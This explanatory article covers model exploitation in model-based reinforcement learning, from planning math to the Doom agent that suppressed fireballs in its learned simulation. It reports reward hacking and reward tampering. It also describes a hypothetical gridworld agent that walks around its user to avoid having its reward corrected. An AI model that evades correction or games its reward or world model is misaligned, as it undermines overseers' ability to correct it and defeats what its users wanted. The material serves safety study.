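# How planners exploit errors in learned world models

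## How an agent plans inside a learned model

Model-based reinforcement learning is a branch of AI in which an agent learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses the predictions to choose what to do. The learned predictor is called a world model. It is useful mainly because real-world trials are slow and sometimes break the robot, while an agent with a model can try thousands of courses of action in it for every one it carries out. However, an agent that searches its model for the highest-scoring plan may choose one that scores well only because the model predicts its results incorrectly. Researchers call this model exploitation.

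### The vocabulary, with a vacuum cleaner

For a robot vacuum cleaner, the *state* is everything that affects what happens next: the robot's position, its battery level, and where the dirt is. An *action* is a command to the wheels for the next second. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every state. The *reward* is a number the designers give each step, perhaps one point per gram of dirt collected and minus fifty for a fall down the stairs.

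Since a good action now can lead to a bad position later, the agent has to count rewards over time. The usual measure is the *discounted return*,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a gram of dirt ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of a gram now. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards matter: 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The value of a policy is the discounted return it earns on average.

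*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a world model as one that takes a state and an action and gives probabilities for the next state, the next observation and the reward. The vacuum cleaner cannot observe its state directly and has only a camera picture, so most current designs add a compression step. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), an open-source platform for testing such systems, describes an encoder that turns the picture into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*, and a predictor that takes the latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. Repeatedly feeding the predictor its own output produces an *imagined rollout*, a simulated stretch of experience. The rewards along it add up to the *predicted return*. The *real return* is what the same plan or policy earns in the actual flat, and the *return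 gap* is the predicted return minus the real return.

### Two uses of a model

One way to use a learned model is to train a policy in it. A learning algorithm generates many imagined rollouts, adjusts the policy to increase predicted return, and repeats. After training, the policy can act without the model.

The other use is to search with the model while acting. The agent proposes sequences of actions, scores each by its imagined rollout and carries out the start of one that scores well. This takes more computation per step, but the agent can pursue a new goal without further training. Both uses optimize against the model's predictions, so both can exploit its errors. When the model serves as a practice ground, its errors shape the policy over many updates, while during search they can affect each decision anew.

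A common search procedure is the cross-entropy method (CEM). Suppose the cleaner plans 20 seconds ahead with two wheel speeds per second, so a plan is a list of 40 numbers. In the version that Maes and colleagues implement, the planner works as follows.

1. It starts with a bell curve for each of the 40 numbers, centred on zero or on an earlier plan, and wide enough to cover many possibilities.
2. It draws a batch of candidate plans from these curves. One candidate is always the current centre itself.
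3. It runs every candidate through the world model and scores the imagined rollout.
4. It keeps a small group of the best scorers, the elites, and discards the rest.
5. It moves the centre of each curve to the elites' average and sets the width to their spread, then returns to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the planner outputs the final centre. With 300 candidates per round and 10 rounds, for example, it scores 3,000 plans to produce one. The output is an average of the elites, which dilutes a chance error that raised only one candidate's score but not an error that all the elites share.

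Planners usually embed CEM in *model predictive control* (MPC). The agent encodes its current observation, plans the full 20 seconds, executes only the first action or the first few, then observes and plans again. Replanning keeps small errors from accumulating because each new plan starts from a real observation. It protects less well against an error that recurs whenever the model receives the same input.

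### What the model does not know

A prediction can be uncertain in two ways. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment. No amount of data will settle in advance whether the cat will walk through the hall. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of data. If none of the rooms in the training data contained a full-length mirror, the model has had no chance to learn that the room that appears behind the glass is unreachable, but it could learn this from a few collisions with the mirror.

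Planners have to treat randomness and model error differently. If a model assigns the right probabilities to what the cat might do, averaging over enough imagined rollouts gives the correct expected return, even though each rollout depends partly on luck. But if the model mistakes the mirror for a doorway, averaging does not help, because every rollout comes from the same model and repeats the mistake.

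### Why selection finds errors

A model that overestimates the value of plans as often as it underestimates it can still mislead the agent, because errors that cancel across all plans do not cancel for the plan the agent picks.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyzes this problem in business decisions, where an executive ranks investments by estimated value and picks the top one. Suppose every plan is worth 0, and each estimate equals the true value plus an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Each estimate is unbiased, but the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest positive error.

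| Plans compared | Average apparent worth of the best-looking plan | True worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |

The first two figures are half the expected distance between the largest and smallest draw, which *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* lists as 3.078 for 10 draws and 5.015 for 100. For 1,000 draws, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an approximation of about 3.22, which rises to 3.24 after correcting for the formula's known underestimate. Max Grossmann calculates that the largest of 1,000 draws falls between 2.68 and 4.05 in 95% of cases, so the winner almost always looks better than it is.

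How the bias grows with more search follows from a short proof in 苏 (2025), in *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables*. Call the largest of n errors M and its average E[M]. For any positive number t, the exponential function's convexity gives exp(t·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(t·M)]. The term exp(t·M) cannot exceed the sum of exp(t·error) over all n errors, and the average of that sum is n·exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms,

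E[M] ≤ (log n)/t + t/2,

and the choice t = √(2 log n) makes the right-hand side as small as it gets, namely √(2 log n). Going from a thousand plans to a million raises this ceiling only from about 3.7 to 5.3. So the inflation grows slowly, though without limit.

The size of the model's errors matters far more than the number of plans the agent compares. If the errors have standard deviation σ, every figure in the table is multiplied by σ. Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the inflation for 1,000 plans from 3.24 to 1.62. To get the same reduction by searching less, the agent would have to compare about 12 plans instead of 1,000.

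These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts for any real planner. Two routes that both cross the kitchen share most of their predictions and therefore most of their errors, so 1,000 candidates amount to fewer than 1,000 independent draws, which lowers the inflation. But after its first round, CEM samples near the candidates that scored well. If error contributed to those scores, the next batch clusters around that error.

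An agent can also be disappointed without having made a bad decision. If all plans are worth 0, it loses nothing by choosing any one of them, however wrong its expectations. The correction to that paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixed a faulty simulation, gives results for three options whose true values are increasingly far apart, again measured in standard deviations of the error. When the true values are equal, the expected disappointment is 0.85. At a separation of 1.0, it falls to 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the truly best option 73% of the time. At 3.0, it is only 0.07, and the choice is right 98% of the time. Errors of this size therefore do little harm when a planner is comparing clearly good plans with clearly bad ones.

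Picking the option with the highest estimate does the most harm when some estimates are much noisier than others. A reader's comment under the blog post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled correctly. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die and read anywhere from 36 to 60. Someone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50. Choosing this way favours the options the chooser knows least about. A vacuum cleaner choosing between a familiar kitchen and the room in the mirror has the same problem, because its estimate for the room in the mirror is much less reliable.

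The post recommends Smith and Winkler's correction, which combines each estimate with a prior expectation by Bayes' rule. The noisier the estimate, the further this pulls it towards the prior. If all the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, the correction lowers the expectations without changing the ranking, but in the box example it changes the choice. This is difficult for a planner because the method requires knowing how noisy each estimate is. The noise level was printed on each box, but the output of a single neural network trained to predict the next state doesn't include one. The network's predictions can be just as definite when they are far off as when they are right.

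### How errors grow along a rollout

A plan's predicted return is a sum over many steps, each with its own error. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) models this as choosing the largest of several random running totals at the end, when each has a true average of zero. The expected overestimate is exactly the sum of a premium from each step. If the step errors are independent, each with standard deviation σ, a ten-step total has a standard deviation of about 3.2σ, and the best of 100 such plans has a predicted return of about 7.9σ on average, even though its true return is zero. Errors that tend in the same direction at every step add up faster, in proportion to the number of steps.

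That calculation leaves out feedback. In an imagined rollout, the model's output at one step is its input at the next, so a slightly wrong position becomes the starting point for the next prediction. Suppose each step adds an error ε and also increases the existing error by 20%. The total is about 26ε after 10 steps and nearly 1,200ε after 30. If each step shrank the existing error instead, the total would level off, as it does in some physical systems. Zidan and colleagues list compounding prediction errors as one of the field's persistent challenges.

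The drift also carries the rollout into states unlike any in the training data, where new predictions tend to be worse. Maes and colleagues measured this on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. They had world models plan from expert recordings, from random behaviour, and from random behaviour with altered colours, shapes and sizes. Prediction error rose with distance from the training data. Within each setting, however, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so the size of a model's error was a poor predictor of whether the plan would work. This suggests that average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model is good enough to plan with.

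In experiments by Maes and colleagues, TD-MPC2, a planning agent designed to keep collecting experience as it learns, succeeded in only 12% of Push-T trials when it had to learn from a fixed set of recordings. A policy that imitated the same recordings succeeded in 75%. They conjecture that TD-MPC2's planner generated actions unlike those in the recordings, which led the predictor to make wrong predictions. However, planning with other world models trained on the same recordings outperformed imitation, with success rates of 94% for LeWorldModel and 92% for DINO-WM.

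### Inaccuracy, exploitation and reward hacking

Many model failures involve no exploitation. In a separate robustness test on Push-T, changing the background colour cut LeWorldModel's success rate from 50.8% to 6%. This shows that the model is brittle, but not that the search favoured plans that the model misjudged, because the new colour affects every plan the agent considers, good or bad.

A model can even be wrong everywhere and still be safe to optimize. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) constructs a small example, an environment with three states and an incorrect model of it, in which the model misjudges what policies are worth but ranks them all in the right order. An optimizer that trusts this model picks the policy that really is best. The vacuum cleaner's equivalent would be a model that overstates suction by a tenth on every floor. Its predicted returns are all too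 high, and the return gap is positive for every plan, yet the best plan in the model is the best plan in the flat. The mirror is another matter, since there the error lifts one bad route above the good ones. (The paper's formal definition of exploitation rests on this kind of reversed ranking.)

A return gap alone is therefore weak evidence of exploitation. Stronger evidence is a gap that is larger for the plans the optimizer selects than for random plans, or one that widens as the search gets longer. The overstated suction produces about the same proportional gap however hard the agent searches. The mirror produces almost no gap until the search finds the route through it, and from then on the agent heads for the mirror every time.

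Reward hacking exploits a flaw in the reward rather than in the world model. Suppose the designers reward the cleaner for each gram of dirt it picks up, and it learns to empty its dustbin onto the carpet and vacuum up the same dirt again. Its model may have predicted every step correctly, and it does earn the points, but the reward did not match what the owners wanted. A better world model would not help here and might make the trick easier to find, whereas a perfect model would remove the mirror problem entirely. The distinction is less clear when the agent also has to learn the reward, because a mistaken reward in an imagined state is then an error in the agent's own predictions. Reward tampering is a separate failure, in which an agent raises its measured reward by interfering with the reward function, its inputs or the feedback behind it. Planning with a model is decades older than the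 worry about tampering, but agent theorists later proposed one kind of model-based planner partly to remove the incentive to tamper.

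## The proposal to score imagined outcomes with the current reward function

Something has to compute the reward, such as a short program in the vacuum cleaner that reads a dust sensor and adds up the grams. The program, the sensor and any corrections the owner sends are all part of the world the agent acts on, so a capable enough agent could tamper with any of them.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for agent designs that have nothing to gain from tampering with their reward. Some of their examples involve real bugs. In some versions of a Super Mario game, a particular sequence of moves lets a player run arbitrary code, which a capable agent could use to write its own score. Other examples are hypothetical, such as a self-driving car that stops driving after finding a GPS bug that makes it appear to be at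 its destination. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, had earlier called the examples available at the time somewhat contrived and left open whether tampering would matter in practice.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues work through the problem on a small grid. The agent moves rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and its designers want diamonds, but no rocks, in a goal area. At every step it receives

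R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

Each Θ is either +1 or −1. The intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the agent starts with them reversed. Two floor tiles each control one value, which flips when the agent steps on the tile. A user occupies another square, and if the agent walks over that square, both values change to the intended ones. The agent can tamper either by stepping on the tiles or by walking around the user to avoid the correction.

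A standard reward maximizer with an accurate model of the grid sets both values to +1 and collects everything. One rock and one diamond in the goal area earn 0 per step under both the initial and the intended values, but 2 per step when both values are +1.

At time k, this agent chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ), or Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

where Sₜ is the state at time t, Θₜ stands for the reward values in force at that time, and m is the last step. Flipping a tile changes the later Θs and so raises the sum. A *current-reward-function agent* maximizes

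Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

instead. Only a subscript has changed, but the agent now scores every imagined state with the values in force at the moment of planning. By the initial values, flipping the diamond tile and then collecting one rock and one diamond is worth 1 − 1 = 0 per step, while collecting the rock alone is worth 1. The flip gains nothing. Nor can the agent alter Θₖ itself, because that value is already settled when it acts. A model-based agent can adopt this objective directly, since it has predicted states to score.

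But the agent replans at every step, using the values it has at that time. If its values change partway through, it may spend some time pushing rocks into the goal area and then start clearing them out. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency and describe two designs that treat it differently.

One agent design predicts that if its reward values change, its later actions will serve the new values. It scores a correction from the user poorly under the initial values, because the correction would make it stop gathering rocks. So it walks around the user, leaves the tiles alone and fills the goal area with rocks. It finds this plan by computing the best final action for every possible state and setting of the reward values, then the best action before that, and so on back to the present.

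The other design plans as if its current values would govern all its future choices, so it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles. In the published layout, a wall blocks the way to the right of the starting square, and the short way around it crosses the user's square. The agent is corrected as it passes and goes on to collect diamonds as intended. However, it is indifferent to the correction. Its objective would not send it to a user in a remote corner, or make it go around a reward tile on its shortest route.

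Which design is better depends on the purpose. The anticipating agent protects its reward function from accidents. The ignoring agent lets people change its reward function and is easier to build, because it doesn't have to predict how a new reward function would alter its behaviour.

### What the argument assumes

Everitt and colleagues derive these results from *causal influence diagrams*, in which an arrow runs from each quantity to whatever it directly affects. If no chain of arrows runs from the agent's action through the later reward function to the rewards it is maximizing, the agent cannot gain by influencing that function. If there is such a chain, an incentive is possible but not guaranteed, so they claim only that a standard agent *may* have a reason to tamper. For example, a standard agent has no reason to tamper if its reward function already gives the maximum everywhere.

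Each missing arrow is an assumption about the world. For the ignoring agent, two are enough to rule out any incentive to influence its reward function:

- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read it, the agent might gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- The reward function is state-based, so the score of a future state depends on that state alone and not on what the reward function has become by then. A function that paid a bonus for having both tiles at +1 would break this assumption.

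For the anticipating agent, Everitt and colleagues also assume that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, the agent might tamper with the reward function to learn something from the user's reaction. With this assumption, the only incentive the agent can have towards its reward function is to preserve it. They accept that in many settings these assumptions may not fully hold, and suggest judging the consequences case by case.

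### From self-rewriting programs to beliefs

Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who they think may have been the first to run into the problem. He was designing *Gödel machines*, hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that defines their goal. His solution was to judge every rewrite by the program's current goal.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had argued that many kinds of agent would choose to use a "delusion box", a device for rewriting their own observations, if they could find one. To address this, Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed calculating utility, his term for how good an outcome is, from the agent's learned model of the environment instead of from its observations. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen,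 and he judges their happiness by that belief.

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the environment consists of three changing bits, and the agent can observe only one of them. The agent scores a point whenever its previous action matches that bit's current value. It can predict the bit with certainty on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it expects 0.875 points per step. If it fed itself fake observations, it would lose track of the bit and its expected score would fall to 0.5, so it keeps observing the real bit. This incentive depends on the environment being partly random. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model gains nothing from further observation.

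Everitt and colleagues restate the proposal as *belief-based rewards*. In another version of their grid, the agent sees only four squares, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Certain tiles add a fake diamond or rock to the view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. A standard agent covers its whole view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area. A belief-based reward function instead scores the agent's belief state, its model's internal summary of everything it has seen and done. In many current systems, that would be the latent state. An agent that has added fake diamonds to its own view has the information it needs to infer that no diamond is there.

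However, the reward function has to decode those beliefs correctly. Suppose one model encodes "90% sure that it is state 1 rather than state 2" as (0.9, 0.1), and another encodes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for one encoding would encourage the opposite behaviour with the other, and further training can change a model's encoding. The anticipating kind of agent may then have a reason to protect its world model from changes. This is awkward if the model contains mistakes, since retraining is the obvious way to remove them. The ignoring kind has no such incentive, provided its reward function is fixed and its world model is private.

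Everitt and colleagues also warn that the agent may be able to game a reward function by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. They offer only the limited reassurance that the agent's beliefs are interpretable "at least in principle", because the agent has no reason to tamper with its model and so the relationship between states and beliefs stays stable. Hibbard faced an earlier form of the problem. Designers have to specify the goal before the agent has learned its model, perhaps as "John Smith is healthy", and software must later match that description to something in the model. If it finds no match, the agent fails or keeps searching.

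Leike and colleagues included the proposal in a research programme for systems trained on human feedback. In their scheme, people judge an agent's behaviour, a *reward model* learns to predict the judgments, and the agent maximizes the reward model's output. They recommended combining this scheme with model-based reinforcement learning, partly because an agent that scores future outcomes with its current reward model has no incentive to change that model or the register that holds the reward. Such an agent could also discover unacceptable outcomes while planning and ask the user about events that have not yet happened.

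These benefits depend on the reward model being accurate in situations the agent has never visited, and it may not be. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who froze a trained reward model for an Atari game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its actual game score plummeted. The agent had found behaviour that the reward model overrated, without altering the model.

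### A correct reward function and a wrong model

The world model can fail in the same way. A current-reward-function agent with a learned model P̂ picks the plan that maximizes the average of Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over the futures that P̂ predicts, but it gets the average of the same sum over the futures that the real environment P produces. Replacing Θₜ with Θₖ removes a reason to tamper but does not bring P̂ closer to P. The pseudo-code that Everitt and colleagues give for their agents takes the predictive model as an input, along with the current state, and their argument does not cover how the agent got an accurate model.

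The following extension of the gridworld is this reference's illustration, not an experiment from the paper. Suppose the reward values are already correct, with +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The grid contains one of each, and the agent has 20 steps. The only error in its learned model is the prediction that a rock pushed into the corner of the goal area turns into a diamond. No rock entered that corner in the training data. An object that reaches the goal area at step n counts for the remaining 20 − n steps.

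| Plan | Predicted return | Real outcome, scored with the same reward values |
|---|---|---|
| Push the diamond in by step 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Push the rock into the corner by step 5, then the diamond in by step 15 | 15 + 5 = 20 | −15 + 5 = −10 |
| Flip the rock tile, then push the rock to an ordinary goal square by step 10 | −10 | −10 |

A standard reward maximizer would assign +10 to the plan that flips the tile, because it would count the flipped reward. The current-reward-function agent assigns that plan −10 and leaves the tile alone, as the theory predicts. But it then pushes the rock into the corner and ends up 22 points worse off than if it had fetched the diamond. This is a failure by its current reward function, with a return gap of 30.

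The anticipating and ignoring agents make the same choice here, because the reward values never change in the plans they prefer. Belief-based rewards don't help either, because the imagined belief "diamond in the corner" is false, even though the reward function correctly scores it as a diamond. At step 5 the agent can see that the rock is still a rock, but it is too late to replan, because the agent can only push and cannot get behind an object in a corner. The agent doesn't need to look for errors to end up here. It chooses the plan with the false diamond because that plan has the highest score.

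The two failures leave different evidence. After tampering, measured reward is high, and the agent's record contains no sign of a problem. After the mistake with the corner, the agent has a disappointing result and an observation that contradicts its model. It could use that observation to correct the model, but only once the rock is already in the corner. Hibbard makes a related point about self-modification. An agent can look ahead to judge a proposed change to its goals, but it cannot judge a more accurate prediction model by looking ahead with its current one. It has to compare predictions with its past experience instead.

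The literature on incentives acknowledges this limit. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, call current-reward-function planning an elegant solution to tampering. They also concede that concerns about limited rationality, or about adversarial inputs to an imperfect system, do not show up prominently when one analyzes the incentives of a rational agent. The 2021 paper likewise leaves open how to specify a good reward function in the first place. It calls for practical algorithms that scale, and for tests in settings where tampering is possible. (Whether Dreamer, a family of agents that learn both a world model and a reward predictor, counts as such an algorithm is a question about those agents in particular.)

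### Applying the principle to training updates

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the principle to the experience an agent learns from. The method treats each new experience, made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, as a proposed change to the agent. If the reward differs noticeably from what a learned reward model predicted, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It then runs both copies from the same starting states and scores them with the agent's current reward model and value estimates. The agent keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

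In the paper's variant of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. An ordinary learner exploits the switch. An agent with the filter rejects experiences that would teach it to do so, because its current estimates score a policy of pushing rocks below one of fetching diamonds. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the filtered agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The method needs some initial data without reward hacking, and it made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

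Opryshko and colleagues prove that if each copy's estimated score is within ε of its true return, accepting an experience can leave the agent at most 2ε worse off than rejecting it. The bound is 2ε because the estimates can each be off by up to ε in opposite directions. The guarantee is useful only when ε is small.

The scoring also needs a way to predict what each copy would do. In most of the experiments, the researchers used the true environment dynamics. A learned model worked as well in the one task where they tried it, a simple grid in which the agent moves a box. The researchers argue that errors shared by both copies tend to cancel, so the model only has to rank the copies correctly. But an error like the one in the corner would not cancel, because it favours a particular behaviour. In another task, a bucket makes every tomato look watered, and the filter worked only when the researchers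 supplied a model that tracked the tomatoes' true condition.

In one comparison, the researchers removed the filter. They froze the reward model after its initial training and trained the agent only on that model's rewards, so nothing the agent encountered could change its objective. The agent performed as well as one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. However, in one of ten runs with a simulated four-legged robot, the policy exploited errors in the frozen reward model. Its predicted return rose far above what the robot could achieve, while its true performance collapsed.

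## The Doom agent that cheated its own simulation

The corner that turns rocks into diamonds was a made-up example, but a similar error appeared in an early agent that trained entirely inside a neural network's simulation of a video game. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built the simulation from recordings of the shooter Doom, then tested the trained agent in the real game.

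The experiment used a small Doom scenario called Take Cover. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the agent can step left, step right or stay where it is. It earns one point for every time step it survives, up to a limit of 2,100, which is about a minute of play. The task counts as solved if the agent averages more than 750 points over 100 consecutive games. The score measures survival, which is what the designers wanted, and the agent can't tamper with the count. In the simulation, however, the model also determines when the agent dies, so an error in the model can change the score.

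### Building the simulation

Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games in which the agent moved at random. Random play lasts about 210 steps on average, so the recordings contain roughly two million frames. The researchers then trained three components, one after another.

The first is an image encoder, a type of network called a *variational autoencoder*. It compresses each frame of 64 by 64 colour pixels (12,288 numbers) into a latent state of 64 numbers, and is trained to rebuild the frame from them. This training doesn't prioritise fireballs over bricks. The encoder reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls in detail, but the simulation couldn't keep track of the number of monsters.

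The second component, the predictor, is a recurrent network, which carries a memory, called its *hidden state*, from one step to the next. It uses the current latent state, the action and the hidden state to predict the next latent state as a mixture of five bell curves, each with its own weight, centre and width. A mixture suits events that either happen or don't, such as a monster throwing a fireball, for which a single best guess might be something in between. At each imagined step, the program picks one of the curves at random according to the weights and draws the next latent state from it. The predictor also estimates the probability that the agent has just died, and the game ends if the estimate exceeds 50%.

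The third component, the controller, chooses the actions. It multiplies each of its 1,088 inputs by a weight, adds up the results and squashes the total into the range from −1 to 1. The lowest third of that range means left, the middle third means stay, and the highest third means right. The controller's 1,088 weights are its only adjustable numbers, compared with about six million in the encoder and predictor combined.

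The controller had so few weights that Ha and Schmidhuber could tune it by trial and error, using an evolutionary method called CMA-ES. It resembles the cross-entropy method, but here each candidate is a complete set of controller weights instead of a sequence of actions, and the method also learns which weights to vary together. Each generation had 64 candidate controllers, which practised only in imagined games and never in the real one. Each candidate played 16 games with different random seeds, and its average survival time determined how strongly it influenced the next generation.

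### Fireballs that never formed

In the first experiments, the agent found a way of moving that exploited the learned simulation but would not work in the real game. In some rollouts, it kept the monsters in the simulation from firing a single shot. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear.

Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this to the controller reaching states unlike those in the training data. Game length is probably part of the problem. An imagined game that runs to the limit lasts ten times as long as the average recording, so the model had few, if any, examples of what happens that late.

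The controller might also have been able to exploit the 50% rule for death, although the paper doesn't report that it did. A state with a 40% predicted chance of death counts as safe, so an agent could in principle stay in such states indefinitely. If the program had sampled deaths at the predicted probability, the agent would have survived only a couple of steps there on average. Ha and Schmidhuber chose the cutoff because death is rare at any single step and they found the rule more stable.

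*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the story in its collection of 26 cases in which AI systems surprised their developers. It groups the agent with those that exploited a weakness in their environment, not with those that gamed a badly chosen objective. That seems right, because "stay alive" was the correct goal.

### What the controller could see

Ha and Schmidhuber suggest why the exploit was easy to find. Only 64 of the controller's 1,088 inputs describe the current picture, and the other 1,024 are the predictor's hidden state. They compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory, and argue that the controller could look for ways to manipulate that memory directly.

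"Directly" is a little strong, since the controller can affect the hidden state only by moving left, moving right or staying put. But it has an advantage in being able to read that state. The program computes the next imagined frame from the hidden state, so a pattern there may indicate that a fireball is likely before one appears in the picture. A controller can evolve weights that respond to this pattern with whichever movement makes the fireball less likely.

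The trick stops working in the real game because the game's code, not the predictor's hidden state, controls when the monsters fire. The predictor still runs alongside the game, updating its hidden state from real frames, and the controller still reads that state. But the state now only summarizes what has happened so far.

A controller that received only the picture, without this access, could still exploit the model. CMA-ES compares only scores, so it would favour any movement pattern that happened to suppress fireballs. The paper reports no Doom controller without this access, so it is unknown how much the access contributed.

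Removing the hidden state would also hurt performance. In Ha and Schmidhuber's car racing experiment, the controllers trained in the real game, so they had no simulation to exploit. A controller that received only the latent state scored 632 ± 251, and one that also received the hidden state scored 906 ± 21. Much of the benefit may come from having a memory. Risi and Stanley (2019), in *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models*, list a score of 870 ± 120 for a version whose recurrent network had random, untrained weights. Such a network retains traces of recent frames without having learned to predict anything. It might therefore give a controller a memory without revealing how the simulation works, though none of these papers includes a test of this in Doom.

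### Temperature as a remedy

Ha and Schmidhuber responded by making the simulation more random. The *temperature*, τ, controls how much randomness the program adds when it draws the next latent state. At τ = 1, the program samples from the mixture exactly as the predictor learned it. At other values, it raises each curve's weight to the power 1/τ, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and multiplies each curve's width by √τ. This scheme comes from Ha's earlier work on generating sketches.

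Suppose the predictor has learned that a monster fires 10% of the time in some situation. At a temperature τ of 1.15, the chance rises to about 13%, and at 1.30 to about 16%. High temperatures make unlikely events like this more common, but they also make the other predictions less precise. At 0.5 the chance falls to 1.2%, and at 0.1 to about 3 in 10 billion, so low temperatures nearly eliminate unlikely events.

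Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game. Each score is the average survival time ± the standard deviation across games.

| Temperature | Score in imagination | Score in the real game | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
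| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random play | not reported | 210 ± 108 | |

The agent trained at 0.10 was nearly perfect in imagination and no better than random play in the real game. (Ha and Schmidhuber describe it as worse than random, but over 100 games a difference of 17 steps could easily be chance.) They explain that at this temperature the imagined monsters don't fire "no matter what the agent does", because the program never selects the curve in which a fireball appears. Every controller therefore gets an almost perfect score without needing the fireball exploit, and evolution has nothing to select for. The model is badly wrong, but it overrates all controllers equally, like the vacuum cleaner's model that overstates suction on every floor.

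The row for 1.00 is better evidence of exploitation, because monsters do fire at that setting and the agent still did worse in the real game than in the simulation. But the paper gives no simulated score for random play, so part of the gap of 277 may come from a simulation that was too easy for any agent. The clearest evidence that the controller exploited the model is the paper's description of what it did to the fireballs, though the paper gives no score for that behavior.

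Added noise makes an exploit unreliable. To suppress a fireball, the controller has to steer the simulation into a particular condition and hold it there, and any random draw can disrupt that condition. If a trick works on 99% of fireballs, an agent that faces 20 of them escapes them all 82% of the time. If noise reduces the trick's success rate to 90%, that figure drops to 12%. Noise affects dodging less, because the agent can react to a fireball wherever it appears. Since each controller's fitness is its average over 16 games, evolution begins to favour dodging over the trick.

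The noise does this without correcting any of the model's errors, and it makes the simulation less accurate. Ha and Schmidhuber describe the temperature as a trade-off between realism and exploitability. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulation was harder than the real game, which is why the agent scored higher in the real game than in training.

At 1.30, the simulation was too random. Imagined fireballs change course unpredictably, and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. When luck decides more of the games, it is harder to tell a good controller from a mediocre one by its average score, so evolution selects less reliably. The controller also adapts to dangers that the real game doesn't contain. The agent trained at 1.30 played more cautiously, and its results varied much less between games, but its average of 753 only just passed the threshold. Its predicted return was almost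 exactly right, giving it the return gap closest to zero, but the agent trained at 1.15 survived over 300 steps longer on average in the real game.

### How far the result can be trusted

The improvement from 868 to 1092 between temperatures of 1.00 and 1.15 is about three times its standard error, so luck in individual games is unlikely to explain it. But the paper gives only one result per temperature, and another round of training might have produced a different controller. Wellmer and Kwok (2021), in *Dropout's Dream Land*, could not reproduce the temperature results. An agent trained in their own world model, without temperature adjustment, averaged 849 ± 499 over 1,000 real games, close to the original result at 1.00. The guide to the released code, *world models experiments* (2018), uses a temperature of 1.25 instead of 1.15 and gives an expected average above 900. The released agent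 averaged 959 ± 564 when retested in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020).

The broader idea that disturbing a simulation makes it harder to exploit has more support. Wellmer and Kwok trained the predictor with some units switched off, then switched off a random 10% of its units at every step of controller training. This raised the real Doom score from 849 to 933. The predictor was no more accurate than before on recorded Doom games, so they credit the gain to the disturbance. They also added noise to the latent state in car racing, with controllers trained entirely in the model. A little noise raised the real score from 399 to 455, and a lot of it cut the score to 147. Ha and Schmidhuber found the same rise and fall with temperature, but Wellmer and Kwok point out that temperature is hard to apply to a model that doesn't output probabilities.

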